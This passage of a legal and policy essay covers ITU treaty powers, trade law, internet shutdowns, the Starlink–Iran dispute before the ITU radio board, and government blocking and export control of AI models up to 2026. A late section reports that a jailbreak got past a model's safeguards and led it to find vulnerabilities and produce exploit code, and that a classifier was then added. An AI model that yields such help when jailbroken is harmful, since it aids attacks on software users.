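Governments never agreed on whether to try again. Expert groups reviewed the regulations and reported in 2018 and 2022 without agreeing on whether a new text was needed. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that another group had finished its work before the ITU's plenipotentiary conference opened in Doha on 9 November 2026. Two days before the opening, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, which sets out how the ITU conducts these reviews. CircleID also reported that some proposals sought to reopen negotiations on the treaty and others to end the review process.

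The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the engineers who write internet standards, opposed a new conference. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that one could revive the split of 2012 and lead to treaty rules on matters that existing bodies handle better. Companies, engineers and civil society groups take part in those bodies alongside governments. The paper also opposed making the senders of internet traffic pay for its delivery, an idea that was evidently still under discussion after the Dubai conference.

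These objections are more convincing as a forecast than as an argument of principle. A second conference would bring together the same opposed governments, with less trust among them than in 2012. But the existing bodies give most influence to those who can pay to take part, and a small country with expensive links may reasonably prefer a forum where it has a vote. The Internet Society attends the ITU as an observer, without a vote.

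CircleID noted that the ITU's announcement at the close of the conference, on 27 November, leaves out how the dispute ended. The Final Acts would show this, but outsiders still cannot read them. Most of the states that attended signed them, so there was evidently no walkout on the scale of the one in Dubai.

### What the ITU may do about AI

The ITU has a narrow mandate on AI, which comes from a resolution that governments adopted in Bucharest. *Resolution 214* (2022) directs the ITU to study how AI can make telecommunications more efficient and to encourage networks that can support AI, "within its mandate and core competencies". It leaves principles for AI systems to the other bodies already working on them, and it has no rule on AI outputs or on who may use a model from abroad.

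The ITU's activities have grown well beyond that summary. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the governing council in March, counts more than 100 AI activities and over 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress. Most concern networks, video compression and similar technical matters. But the ITU also runs a course in which officials draft five-year plans for governing AI, and it helps run the secretariat for the UN's scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI governance.

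Six proposals to amend the ITU's artificial intelligence resolution were before the conference in Doha. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, described five of them as modest in a CircleID opinion article, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The United States had helped propose the original resolution in 2022, with Canada and European governments. The reversal fits its wider policy. Earlier in 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to the news site Common Dreams.

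*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. That wording would fit either the old mandate or a slightly broader one, so it does not show whether the American prohibition survived in some form. The ITU has not made the amended resolution public. Of the listed priorities, the safe use of telecommunications by children comes closest to content.

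If the prohibition failed, the ITU would probably influence AI through its standards. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that standards bodies do the real governing when countries cannot agree on treaties, and that China has understood this better than other countries. The ITU is already writing standards on identity management for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. ITU standards are voluntary until a government writes them into law. A regulator could then require every agent on its networks to carry an approved identity and block those without one. Officials would not need to read any messages to enforce this rule, so a clause excluding content would not apply to it. The rule could be a security measure or a control on foreign AI, depending on who could get approval.

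### Trade law as a second route

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can apply when a government blocks a foreign website, because it may also be blocking a foreign business. Under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services, each member lists the kinds of service it opens to foreign suppliers. A member may depart from these commitments in certain cases, such as when a measure is "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". This exception resembles the ITU's list of dangerous, illegal and indecent messages, but WTO judges test whether the government's reason is good enough.

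The first big case came from Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of fewer than 100,000 people that licensed online casinos. US federal laws against remote betting kept those casinos from serving American customers. The United States said it had never meant to open gambling to foreigners. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, held in *US–Gambling* that the services the United States had committed to open included gambling, and that a total ban on supplying it from abroad broke that commitment.

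The judges then turned to public morals, which the earlier panel had defined as standards of right and wrong conduct that a community or nation maintains. This definition leaves a government wide freedom to decide what it considers immoral. The United States defended its ban as a response to money laundering, organised crime, fraud and gambling by children. To decide whether the ban was necessary, the judges weighed the importance of those aims, how far the ban served them and how much trade it restricted. They also asked whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A government must show that its measure is necessary, but it doesn't have to identify every alternative. If the complaining state proposes one, the government must show why it wouldn't achieve the same aims. The panel had faulted the United States for not negotiating with Antigua first. The Appellate Body disagreed, because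 talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative to a ban. It found the laws necessary.

The United States still lost part of the case because it could not show that it held its own companies to the same standard. The exception also forbids a state to apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, and an American statute on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets across state lines.

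*China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, decided in December 2009, dealt directly with censorship. China allowed only approved state-owned companies to import books, newspapers, films and recordings, though on joining the WTO it had promised to open importing to all enterprises. It argued that the rule protected public morals because the importers checked the content of each item before it entered the country, and the state had to be able to rely on them.

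The United States did not dispute that China could ban the material, but argued that China did not need state-owned importers to do so. The Appellate Body agreed that the government could check the content itself, which would be less restrictive, and found that China had not shown this would be too great a burden. The requirement to use state-owned importers therefore failed the necessity test, and the judges did not have to consider discrimination. The ruling changed who could import the material but left the list of forbidden content untouched.

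Trade law limits governments far more than the ITU's clause does. A government might, for example, block a foreign video service because a few of its films are indecent, while a local service shows the same films. Under Article 34 of the ITU's Constitution, it can cut off the connections without giving notice or reasons to anyone abroad. Under trade law, if it has opened that sector to foreign suppliers, it must show that the block protects morals. If the other state suggests removing only those films or checking viewers' ages, the government must explain why neither would work. It must also explain why the local service is still running, and it would probably lose the case.

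Trade law has large gaps, however. It protects suppliers, and only a government can bring a case, so a viewer has no claim and a dissident who publishes a free newsletter would be unlikely to find a state willing to sue. A country that never opened the sector to foreign suppliers has much less to justify. Under trade law, a government can also censor as heavily as it likes if it bans the same material from domestic and foreign suppliers alike.

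A separate exception covers action that a state "considers" necessary to protect its essential security interests, for instance during a war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, but they leave it largely to the state to decide what the emergency requires. A government with a weak argument about morals therefore has a reason to call the same block a security measure.

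Winning a case may not bring much relief either. The United States did not lift its ban after *US–Gambling*, and in 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by withholding up to $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual property, far less than the $3.4 billion it had sought. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, and a losing government could then stall a ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard.

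## Internet shutdowns and the Starlink dispute, 2011 to 2026

On the night of 27 January 2011, as protests against President Hosni Mubarak spread, the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet companies to disconnect. Networks find one another by announcing which addresses they can reach. Within about an hour the Egyptian companies withdrew most of these announcements, and the rest of the world no longer had a route to their customers. Service returned on 2 February. Vodafone, one of the mobile operators, said that Egyptian law allowed the authorities to give the order and required the company to comply.

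Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown was a suspension of service under the ITU Constitution, which Article 35 lets a state order at will. A suspension in 1914 mainly hurt merchants and people with relatives abroad. The 2011 shutdown also stopped Egyptians from reaching one another, because they talked to their neighbours through the same companies that carried international traffic, and often through foreign websites.

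Governments have since made shutdowns more selective. Some switch off mobile data but leave on the fixed lines that banks and ministries use. Others block a few messaging apps or slow the network until photographs and video will not load. In November 2019 Iran cut most connections abroad for about a week but kept a domestic network running, so many local services still worked.

### Counting shutdowns

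The most widely used count of internet shutdowns comes from Access Now, a digital rights organisation that coordinates a coalition campaigning against them. In 2024 it recorded 296 shutdowns in 54 countries, then the highest total on record, up from 283 in 39 countries in 2023. Myanmar (85), India (84), Pakistan (21) and Russia (19) accounted for about seven in ten.

Access Now counts as a shutdown any deliberate disruption that makes the internet or an electronic communication service unusable for a particular population or place. The total includes blocked apps and slowdowns as well as complete blackouts. Its researchers collect reports from the press, companies and member groups, and check them against measurements of network traffic where they can.

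This method counts events, so a few hours without mobile data during school exams counts as much as a blackout lasting months. It also makes relatively open countries look worse. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the authorities must publish their shutdown orders, and Indian newspapers report cuts district by district, while a government that publishes nothing may be left off the list. The small rise in the total from 2023 to 2024 could easily be noise, but the increase from 39 countries to 54 is less likely to be.

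### Do Articles 34 and 35 justify a shutdown?

Governments usually defend shutdowns under their own security or telecommunications laws and seldom mention the ITU. Commentators mention it more often, noting that Articles 34 and 35 appear to permit shutdowns.

On 1 May 2026 Iran's ambassador in Geneva, Bahreini (2026), told the ITU's governing Council that Articles 34, 35 and 45 of the ITU Constitution recognise both the public's right to telecommunication services and the sovereign right of states to regulate their systems. The public's right is in Article 33, and Articles 34 and 35 contain only the powers to override it. Bahreini was asking for help to rebuild networks damaged in the American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February, and he also complained of unauthorised services reaching Iran from neighbouring countries. A sovereign right as broad as the one he described would also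 cover a shutdown, although he wasn't defending one.

Article 35 fits a government that cuts all its links abroad. It fits less well when a government switches off mobile data in one province, because the international service as a whole continues. Many shutdowns, like blocks on single apps, therefore arguably require no notice to other states under the Constitution.

Few governments seem to give notice of shutdowns when they must, though this is hard to establish. The first news of a blackout normally comes from traffic measurements or from people who have lost contact with their families. If the ITU circulated a notice each time, Access Now's coalition would hardly need to compile its list from such reports. Governments have little reason to comply, since a notice is a written admission that they ordered the cut. The old refund rule, which rewarded telegraph administrations for prompt notice,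 has no modern equivalent.

### How human rights bodies answered

In June 2011 the freedom of expression experts of the UN and three regional organisations jointly declared that cutting off internet access for whole populations can never be justified, even to protect public order or national security.

In a 2022 report to the Human Rights Council, the UN human rights office cited the coalition's count of 931 shutdowns in 74 countries between 2016 and 2021. It concluded that shutdowns very rarely meet the Covenant's tests of legality, legitimate aim and necessity, mainly because their effects are indiscriminate. A shutdown meant to stop some people from organising violence also stops everyone else from calling a doctor, receiving wages or reporting police abuse. The office said that governments should never impose blanket shutdowns, and that any narrower measure needs a clear legal basis and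 advance notice to the public.

In September 2017 Togo's government cut internet access during protests against the president. Amnesty International's Togo branch, several other organisations and a journalist sued before the court of ECOWAS, the economic community of West African states. Togo argued that it had acted to protect national security because the protests could have turned into civil war. On 25 June 2020 the court held that internet access is so closely tied to freedom of expression that the law must protect it in the same way. A government could restrict access for security reasons only if a law allowed it, and Togo had not shown that it had such a law. The court awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs, about $3,400, and ordered Togo to prevent similar shutdowns in future.

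The court ruled against Togo on the first of the three tests, because no law authorised the shutdown, so the judgment gives little guidance on what a lawful shutdown would look like. A government could conclude from it that it should pass a law before shutting down the internet. In 2022 the same court held that Nigeria's seven-month block on Twitter was unlawful for the same reason.

### Which treaty prevails

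Neither the UN office nor the ECOWAS court had to choose between human rights law and the ITU Constitution, since a state can obey both by not using its power to suspend telecommunications. A government that wanted to rely on the ITU Constitution against the Covenant would have to argue that the Constitution displaces it. The best text for that argument is Article 46 of the Covenant, but it doesn't support it. Article 46 protects the constitutions of UN specialised agencies, such as the ITU, only where they define the responsibilities of UN organs and agencies, whereas Articles 34 and 35 of the ITU Constitution reserve powers to states.

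Human rights bodies therefore read the ITU powers as subject to the Covenant, so a government bound by both may suspend its service only where the Covenant allows. This is the better reading, and it fits the general rule that a treaty should be interpreted in light of others binding the same states. But no court or ITU body has confirmed it, and it does not protect people in countries that have not ratified the Covenant, such as China and Saudi Arabia. Iran ratified the Covenant in 1975.

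### A connection without a local company

A shutdown works because the government can give orders to the companies that run the links. Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, can reach users without any company in their country. The user's small dish, called a terminal, exchanges signals with satellites a few hundred kilometres overhead, which pass the traffic to a ground station that may be in another country.

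Unlike a satellite television dish, a Starlink terminal transmits as well as receives, so it is legally a radio station in the country where it is located. Governments have licensed radio stations for more than a century.

In September 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody, the United States widened its sanctions exemptions for internet services in Iran. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was activating Starlink. Terminals began to reach Iran without its government's permission, and Iran complained to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which rules on disputes about the use of frequencies. The board first considered the complaint in March 2023 and has discussed it at every meeting since.

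The main rules are in the Radio Regulations and in Resolution 22, which the World Radiocommunication Conference adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023. They divide responsibility between the state where a terminal is located and the notifying administration, the state that registered the satellite system's frequencies with the ITU. Norway was originally Starlink's only notifying administration.

| Rule | Duty |
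|---|---|
| Radio Regulations, No. 18.1 | No private person or company may run a transmitting station without a licence from the government responsible for it |
| Resolution 22, point 1 | A terminal may transmit from a country "only if authorized by that administration" |
| Resolution 22, point 2 | The notifying state must limit use, "to the extent practicable", to terminals the host country has authorised |
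| Resolution 22, point 3(i) | The host state must do what it can to stop unauthorised terminals |
| Resolution 22, point 3(ii) | If the terminals keep transmitting, the notifying state must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible" to settle the matter |

These rules give governments much of what supporters of prior consent wanted from the 1982 resolution on satellite television, by letting them license equipment on their own territory, whatever traffic it carries. No state disputes that a terminal needs the host government's permission, but there is disagreement about who has to act when smugglers bring one in without it.

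### Iran's evidence and the first replies

Iran's first complaint contained few details, and the ITU board asked for more. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, which collects the board's decisions, shows that by the board's next meeting Iran had used a terminal inside the country to connect to an internet exchange abroad. In the autumn Iran reported that people had imported the terminals illegally and held subscriptions registered to foreign addresses. Nobody had applied for an Iranian licence. The board then asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately, and rejected the idea that a ban in Starlink's terms of service was enough.

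The two governments replied in March 2024 that Starlink sold its service only in countries that had authorised it, and that it checked the address on each account. SpaceX had also shut down every terminal that Iran had identified. The United States said that an operator could not practicably verify the location of every terminal that contacted its satellites.

This last argument had a weakness. When someone in Iran switched on a terminal, Starlink displayed a warning in English and Persian, so the system evidently had the terminal's location. The board also cited public reports that SpaceX had used location to end service across whole areas elsewhere.

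The board had relied on Resolution 25, an older text on satellite phone services. Norway also argued that this resolution covered only frequencies below 3 GHz, which would exclude Starlink. The board answered that the resolution's operative part mentions no frequencies.

Iran's efforts were also open to question. It was supposed to do what it could to find the terminals. It said that they were small and portable and the country was vast and mountainous. Until 2025 the board repeatedly noted that Iran had not described what it had tried.

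### From capability to duty

The board set out its position most fully between November 2024 and July 2025. It accepted that SpaceX did not have to track terminals licensed in other countries or remove Iran from its satellites' coverage. But it held that once Iran had reported unauthorised transmissions, Norway and SpaceX had to act as far as practicable, even if Iran could not supply a list of terminals. In March 2025 the board concluded that an operator able to locate the terminals using its network must disable those that a country has not authorised, and this conclusion has governed the case since.

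Norway and the United States objected that Iran had shown no evidence of terminals in operation, and that the text didn't state the duty the board had read into it. In July 2025 the board conceded that the duty was "not explicitly stated", but said Resolution 22 implied that operators must use any means available and necessary.

By November 2025, Norway was unwilling to impose the board's decisions on SpaceX without an explicit rule, and said it was not the board's place to interpret what the 2019 conference had intended. The board replied that if the host state had to find every terminal before anyone helped, the task would be impossible and the resolution pointless.

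The wording favours the board, because a company that can switch off a terminal and chooses not to is hardly helping its government to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible". But the board inferred the specific duty to disable terminals, so a government can object that it never agreed to it. The United States later argued that if states had already accepted such a duty, the 2027 radio conference would hardly need to consider measures against unauthorised terminals. Beaumier, a member of the board, answered that governments were proposing amendments to make the duty explicit, not because they thought the board had gone too far. That is a fair account of their motives, but the proposals also suggest that the present text is less clear than the board would like.

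### Norway found in breach

By the time the board met in March 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iran had written in January that unauthorised terminals were contributing to "terrorist operations", and in February it sent new measurements showing that Starlink still worked on its territory. It asked the board to start suspending Starlink's frequency assignments, the ITU registrations that give a satellite system international recognition for the frequencies it uses.

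Norway did not reply. The United States, which had by then registered some of Starlink's frequencies itself, told the board that it was exceeding its mandate and rewriting what conferences had agreed. It also described the protests in Iran and the Iranian government's shutdown of the internet. According to the ITU minutes, the official who introduced the case thought much of that information was beyond the board's remit. He added that Iran was reportedly jamming Starlink on its own territory, and that international law did not strictly prohibit this.

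The board found that Norway had not complied with Resolution 22, Resolution 25 or Article 18 of the Radio Regulations. It urged both governments to have SpaceX disable the terminals immediately. It also concluded that it had no authority to suspend frequency assignments on the ground that a state had ignored Resolution 22. Fianko, another member, said that the board had used all the tools it had and had no mandate to enforce its decisions.

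The board's one strong sanction is to cancel frequency assignments that nobody uses, which the regulations allow because other countries may need them. At the same meeting it cancelled the assignments of a small Saudi satellite network because Saudi Arabia had not answered letters asking whether the satellite was still operating. The regulations contain no such penalty for a system that operates in a country that has not licensed it.

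The next meeting, from 29 June to 3 July 2026, changed little. Neither Norway nor the United States replied, and the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026) repeats the March requests and the admission about suspension. The board also noted that Resolution 22 could not be interpreted as setting separate rules for terminals on the move unless a conference decided so. Iran had brought a second complaint, about what the satellite channel Iran International broadcast, and the board held that content was outside its mandate.

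On 4 October Iran's foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador, as Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) reported. An Iranian official quoted in Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) said that the board's decisions obliged Norway to act. Iranian state media have an obvious interest in this account, but the official's claim about Norway's obligation matches what the board wrote.

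### Where SpaceX did switch terminals off

The board bases its argument about capability on what SpaceX has done elsewhere. In January 2026, shortly before Uganda's presidential election, a headline in Space Intel Report gave 24 hours as the time needed to switch off illegal terminals there, compared with more than two years of unsuccessful effort in Iran. The board had also noted in November 2025 that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in a single area. SpaceX disabled those terminals on its own initiative, so the case shows what the company can do but not how it responds to governments.

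Technical difficulty therefore doesn't explain the difference. An ITU official told the board in March that where an operator runs a legitimate service, unauthorised use costs it money and damages its reputation, so everyone involved wants to stop it. SpaceX has no licensed business in Iran to protect, and the American government wants Iranians to have uncensored access. A company deciding case by case will tend to obey the governments it hopes to work with, and neither Resolution 22 nor the board can prevent that.

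### What the 2027 conference will decide

The board will report the Iranian case to the world radio conference of 2027, which China is hosting, and planned to discuss a second draft of that report at its meeting of 26 to 30 October 2026. The conference can change the rules, which the board cannot do. Its agenda item 1.5 covers measures to limit unauthorised terminals that use low-orbit satellites, as Starlink's do. PolicyTracker's *New research notes added to WRC-27 dossier* calls it probably the most contentious item in its note on fixed and broadcasting satellite services.

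One option is to write the duty to locate and disable terminals into Resolution 22. A more drastic option, described in *Agenda Item 1.5*, a briefing by the satellite industry association GSOA, would require operators to exclude a country's whole territory from a system's service area if they can do so without harming service elsewhere, which they do not have to do now. A government would then no longer have to complain about terminals, because the satellites would not serve its territory.

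Kane and Scherer (2026), in *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27*, warn that China and other rivals will push for rules hostile to American satellite interests. An explicit duty would constrain SpaceX more than any other company. But the governments that want one are not all American adversaries, and some only want foreign operators to apply for a licence, as domestic operators do.

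### A licensing rule or help with a blackout?

The case for the board is that it applied a rule that protects every country equally. A state that cannot decide who transmits from its territory cannot manage its frequencies, tax the service or investigate crimes committed over it. If Norway may ignore the rule because it dislikes Iran's government, another state may ignore it in Norway. The board also ruled only on the equipment and refused to consider Iran's complaint about a broadcaster's content.

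Critics can reply that equal rules have very unequal effects. Iran had shut down its internet during the protests, and a smuggled terminal was one of the few ways left to reach the outside world. Disabling every terminal would have completed the blackout. The board's March decision does not mention the public's right to correspond or the Covenant, so the board did not address whether Iran's refusal to allow the service was itself lawful.

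Resolution 22 also poses a risk to users that the dispute has largely overlooked. It invites governments to help one another identify unauthorised terminals, including by geolocation. Telling the Iranian authorities where a terminal is could lead to its owner's arrest, whereas switching it off only cuts the connection. By March 2026 the ITU had not expressly asked for that kind of help, and the ITU official thought a request might now be futile.

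The board has the better argument under current law. Iran's breach of its duties to its own people would not release Norway from the Radio Regulations, just as Cubans' rights did not entitle the United States to a television channel. But the critics are right about the consequences, and the 2027 conference could respond by requiring operators to disable terminals at a government's request, except while that government has suspended its own international service. It could also forbid operators to hand over users' locations. Governments that rely on shutdowns can vote at the conference and would oppose both the exception and the ban.

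## How governments block, license and withhold AI models, 2023 to 2026

The Radio Regulations cover a Starlink terminal because it is legally a radio station. It is less clear how telecommunication law would classify a chatbot's answer. When a student in Jakarta asks a question of a model running on servers in Virginia, her request crosses the ocean by cable, and the model computes a reply that returns the same way. Whether her government may stop that reply, and whether she has any right to receive it, depends partly on its classification.

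### Is an AI output a telecommunication?

The ITU Constitution's definition of telecommunication includes the transmission of "intelligence of any nature", in the old sense of information. The student's request and the model's reply are therefore telecommunications while they travel, but the computing in between is not, because it transmits nothing to anyone. It is like the work the agent in Warsaw did between reading a telegram from Antwerp and writing the answer, and the telegraph treaties never dealt with that work.

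The rules on public correspondence are harder to apply to AI companies. The student's phone company has to accept her request because the company is open to the public, but the AI company is a customer of international telecommunication services, not a provider of one. If Article 33's promise of equal treatment bound AI companies, they could not choose which countries to serve.

An AI output is almost certainly not a broadcast. The Constitution defines broadcasting as a radio service intended for direct reception by the general public, and the student's answer comes to her alone, by cable. A chatbot's reply on a social network is closer to a broadcast in effect, since anyone can read it, but it still isn't a radio transmission to the public.

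Diplomats' messages are exempt from stoppage under Article 34, and the annex extends the exemption to replies. If a foreign ambassador in Jakarta asks a chatbot a question, the text seems to protect both the question and the answer, though nobody drafted the clause with this in mind. When a model run by a state-owned company answers an ordinary user, the answer isn't protected, because the annex doesn't list state companies among the exempt senders.

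These definitions suggest that a state is already allowed to cut its people's connections to a foreign model, but that no telecommunication treaty requires the provider to change the model's outputs or gives users a right to reach the model. No court or ITU body seems to have ruled on this interpretation.

Governments appear to have a secure treaty basis for blocking AI models. Article 34 of the ITU Constitution applies to private telecommunications regardless of what produced them. Article 35 lets a government suspend service without grounds, so it could block a model outright even if one objects that this means judging answers that don't exist yet.

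The right of access in the preamble to the 2012 International Telecommunication Regulations comes closest to a rule against withholding AI models, but that right belongs to states, and an AI model is not a telecommunication service. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits what a government may block, but it does not oblige a company in another country to serve anyone.

Trade law may treat a chatbot's answer as a service supplied across a border by a foreign company, and a government that blocks it might then have to justify the block under WTO rules that have been applied to gambling sites and imported films. Regulators have added their own categories. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The Commission called it a hybrid search service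 because it can search the web to answer a question. OpenAI, its maker, must meet extra duties by the end of January 2027, such as assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to elections.

### Blocks by receiving states

Governments that have blocked foreign models have relied on their own laws about privacy, obscenity or insult, not on the ITU's clauses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. It covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so regulators there use the powers they already have.

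| Case | Legal basis | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | Data protection law | A data leak, the use of personal data for training, no age checks | Back on 28 April 2023 after changes to privacy notices, objection rights and age checks |
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | Data protection law | The company denied that European law applied to it | App gone from Italian stores; no settlement like OpenAI's that year |
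| Turkey, Grok, July 2025 | Internet law, public order | Insults to the president and to Atatürk | Block on particular posts; Grok stayed available |
| Indonesia, Grok, January 2026 | Rules on online services | Sexual images of real people without their consent | Lifted on 1 February, on conditions, after X promised safeguards |
| Malaysia, Grok, January 2026 | Communications law | The same | Lifted on 23 January after X added safeguards |

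Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, but did not order anyone to block ChatGPT. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI itself closed the service to Italian users. To reopen it, the company published more about its training data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data and asked users to confirm their age, none of which changed the subjects ChatGPT would discuss.

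OpenAI had no European establishment at the time, so any EU country's privacy authority could act against it. OpenAI later made an Irish company responsible for its European users, and in February 2024 the Irish authority became its lead supervisor. The privacy rule behind this works somewhat like country-of-origin control in television, except that an American company's country of origin is wherever it puts its European office.

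The Garante got much less by the same method from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had just become the most downloaded free app in several countries. It asked what data DeepSeek collected and whether the data was stored in China. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante issued its order on 30 January 2025, two days after its first questions. OpenAI had been willing to negotiate because it wanted the European market, which evidently mattered less to DeepSeek.

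Turkey's case is the closest to a traditional stoppage of telecommunications. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X, Musk's social network. In July 2025, some of its replies insulted President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the republic's founder. A court in Ankara ordered a ban on access to the content, and Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish scholar of internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, which was sufficient grounds for the court and would also be sufficient under Article 34 of the ITU's Constitution.

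A court could pick out those posts only because Grok had published them. When a model answers one person over an encrypted connection, the government can only block the whole service or leave it alone. The next user who asks the same question may also get a differently worded answer.

In the first days of 2026, people were using Grok to undress women and sometimes children in photographs, and many of the resulting images appeared on X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and complained that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. People could easily get around the blocks with a virtual private network, and the Grok account on X kept answering.

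On 14 January X announced that its Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would prevent users from generating such images where they are illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia then lifted their blocks on the basis of X's assurances, although journalists testing Grok's separate app still obtained sexualised images after the announcement. Other governments, including Britain's, were also threatening action that week, so the change cannot be attributed to the two blocks alone.

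These cases limit what can be inferred from the ITU texts. No treaty required OpenAI or X to change anything, but a government that could close its market got them to do so within weeks. This leverage depends on the size of the market and how much the company wants it.

### China's system of prior approval

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it opens. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

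A Chinese technical document from early 2024 describes the tests. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those tested. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those tested. Without the second test, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything sensitive. Telegraph officials judged messages one at a time, whereas here the regulator approves a pattern of refusals in advance and the company applies it.

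Under the same document, companies that build on another company's base model must use one that is already registered, which in practice keeps American models out of lawful public chatbots in China. If a foreign provider serving the Chinese public breaks the rules, Article 20 of the Measures requires the regulator to notify the relevant bodies so that they can take "technical measures" against the service. This is a domestic version of the ITU's power to cut off communications, and it also includes no duty to notify anyone abroad.

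The Measures do not cover firms or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The obstacle for Chinese programmers who want an American model for their own work is therefore the American companies' refusal to sell it to them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The telegraph clauses mainly protected states from incoming messages. Article 35 allows a state to suspend outgoing traffic, but a state that did so also cut off its own merchants' messages abroad. AI services are more one-sided, because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, supply the strongest models, and people everywhere else depend on them. In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could use that position.

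On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has far stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

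At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

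Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to specific customers in China. A letter that covered all foreigners was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

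The US government did not have to notify other states of an export control on one company. If it had treated the measure as a suspension of outgoing traffic under Article 35, it would have had to notify every other ITU member immediately. The public learned the terms when Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Legion, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June over the loss of access.

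David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Both sides had an interest in their own account, but the government's willingness to lift the order after one narrow fix fits Anthropic's somewhat better.

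That fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. According to Anthropic, it stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

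Because of an agreement between the United States and one company, users in every country got back a model that refused more requests than before. No other government had a formal say in the result. Malaysia and Indonesia had obtained their changes by closing their own markets, whereas the United States needed to act only on the company that supplied the model.

### Is an answer an export?

The letter relied on the idea that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things a government might try to control this way: the model's weights (its trained parameters), particular dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

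Model weights are the easiest case, since anyone who has them has the model. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect its foreign employees.

The government has a more promising argument that export controls cover a model's outputs. American export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The Commerce Department would have to identify the controlled item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not identify one.

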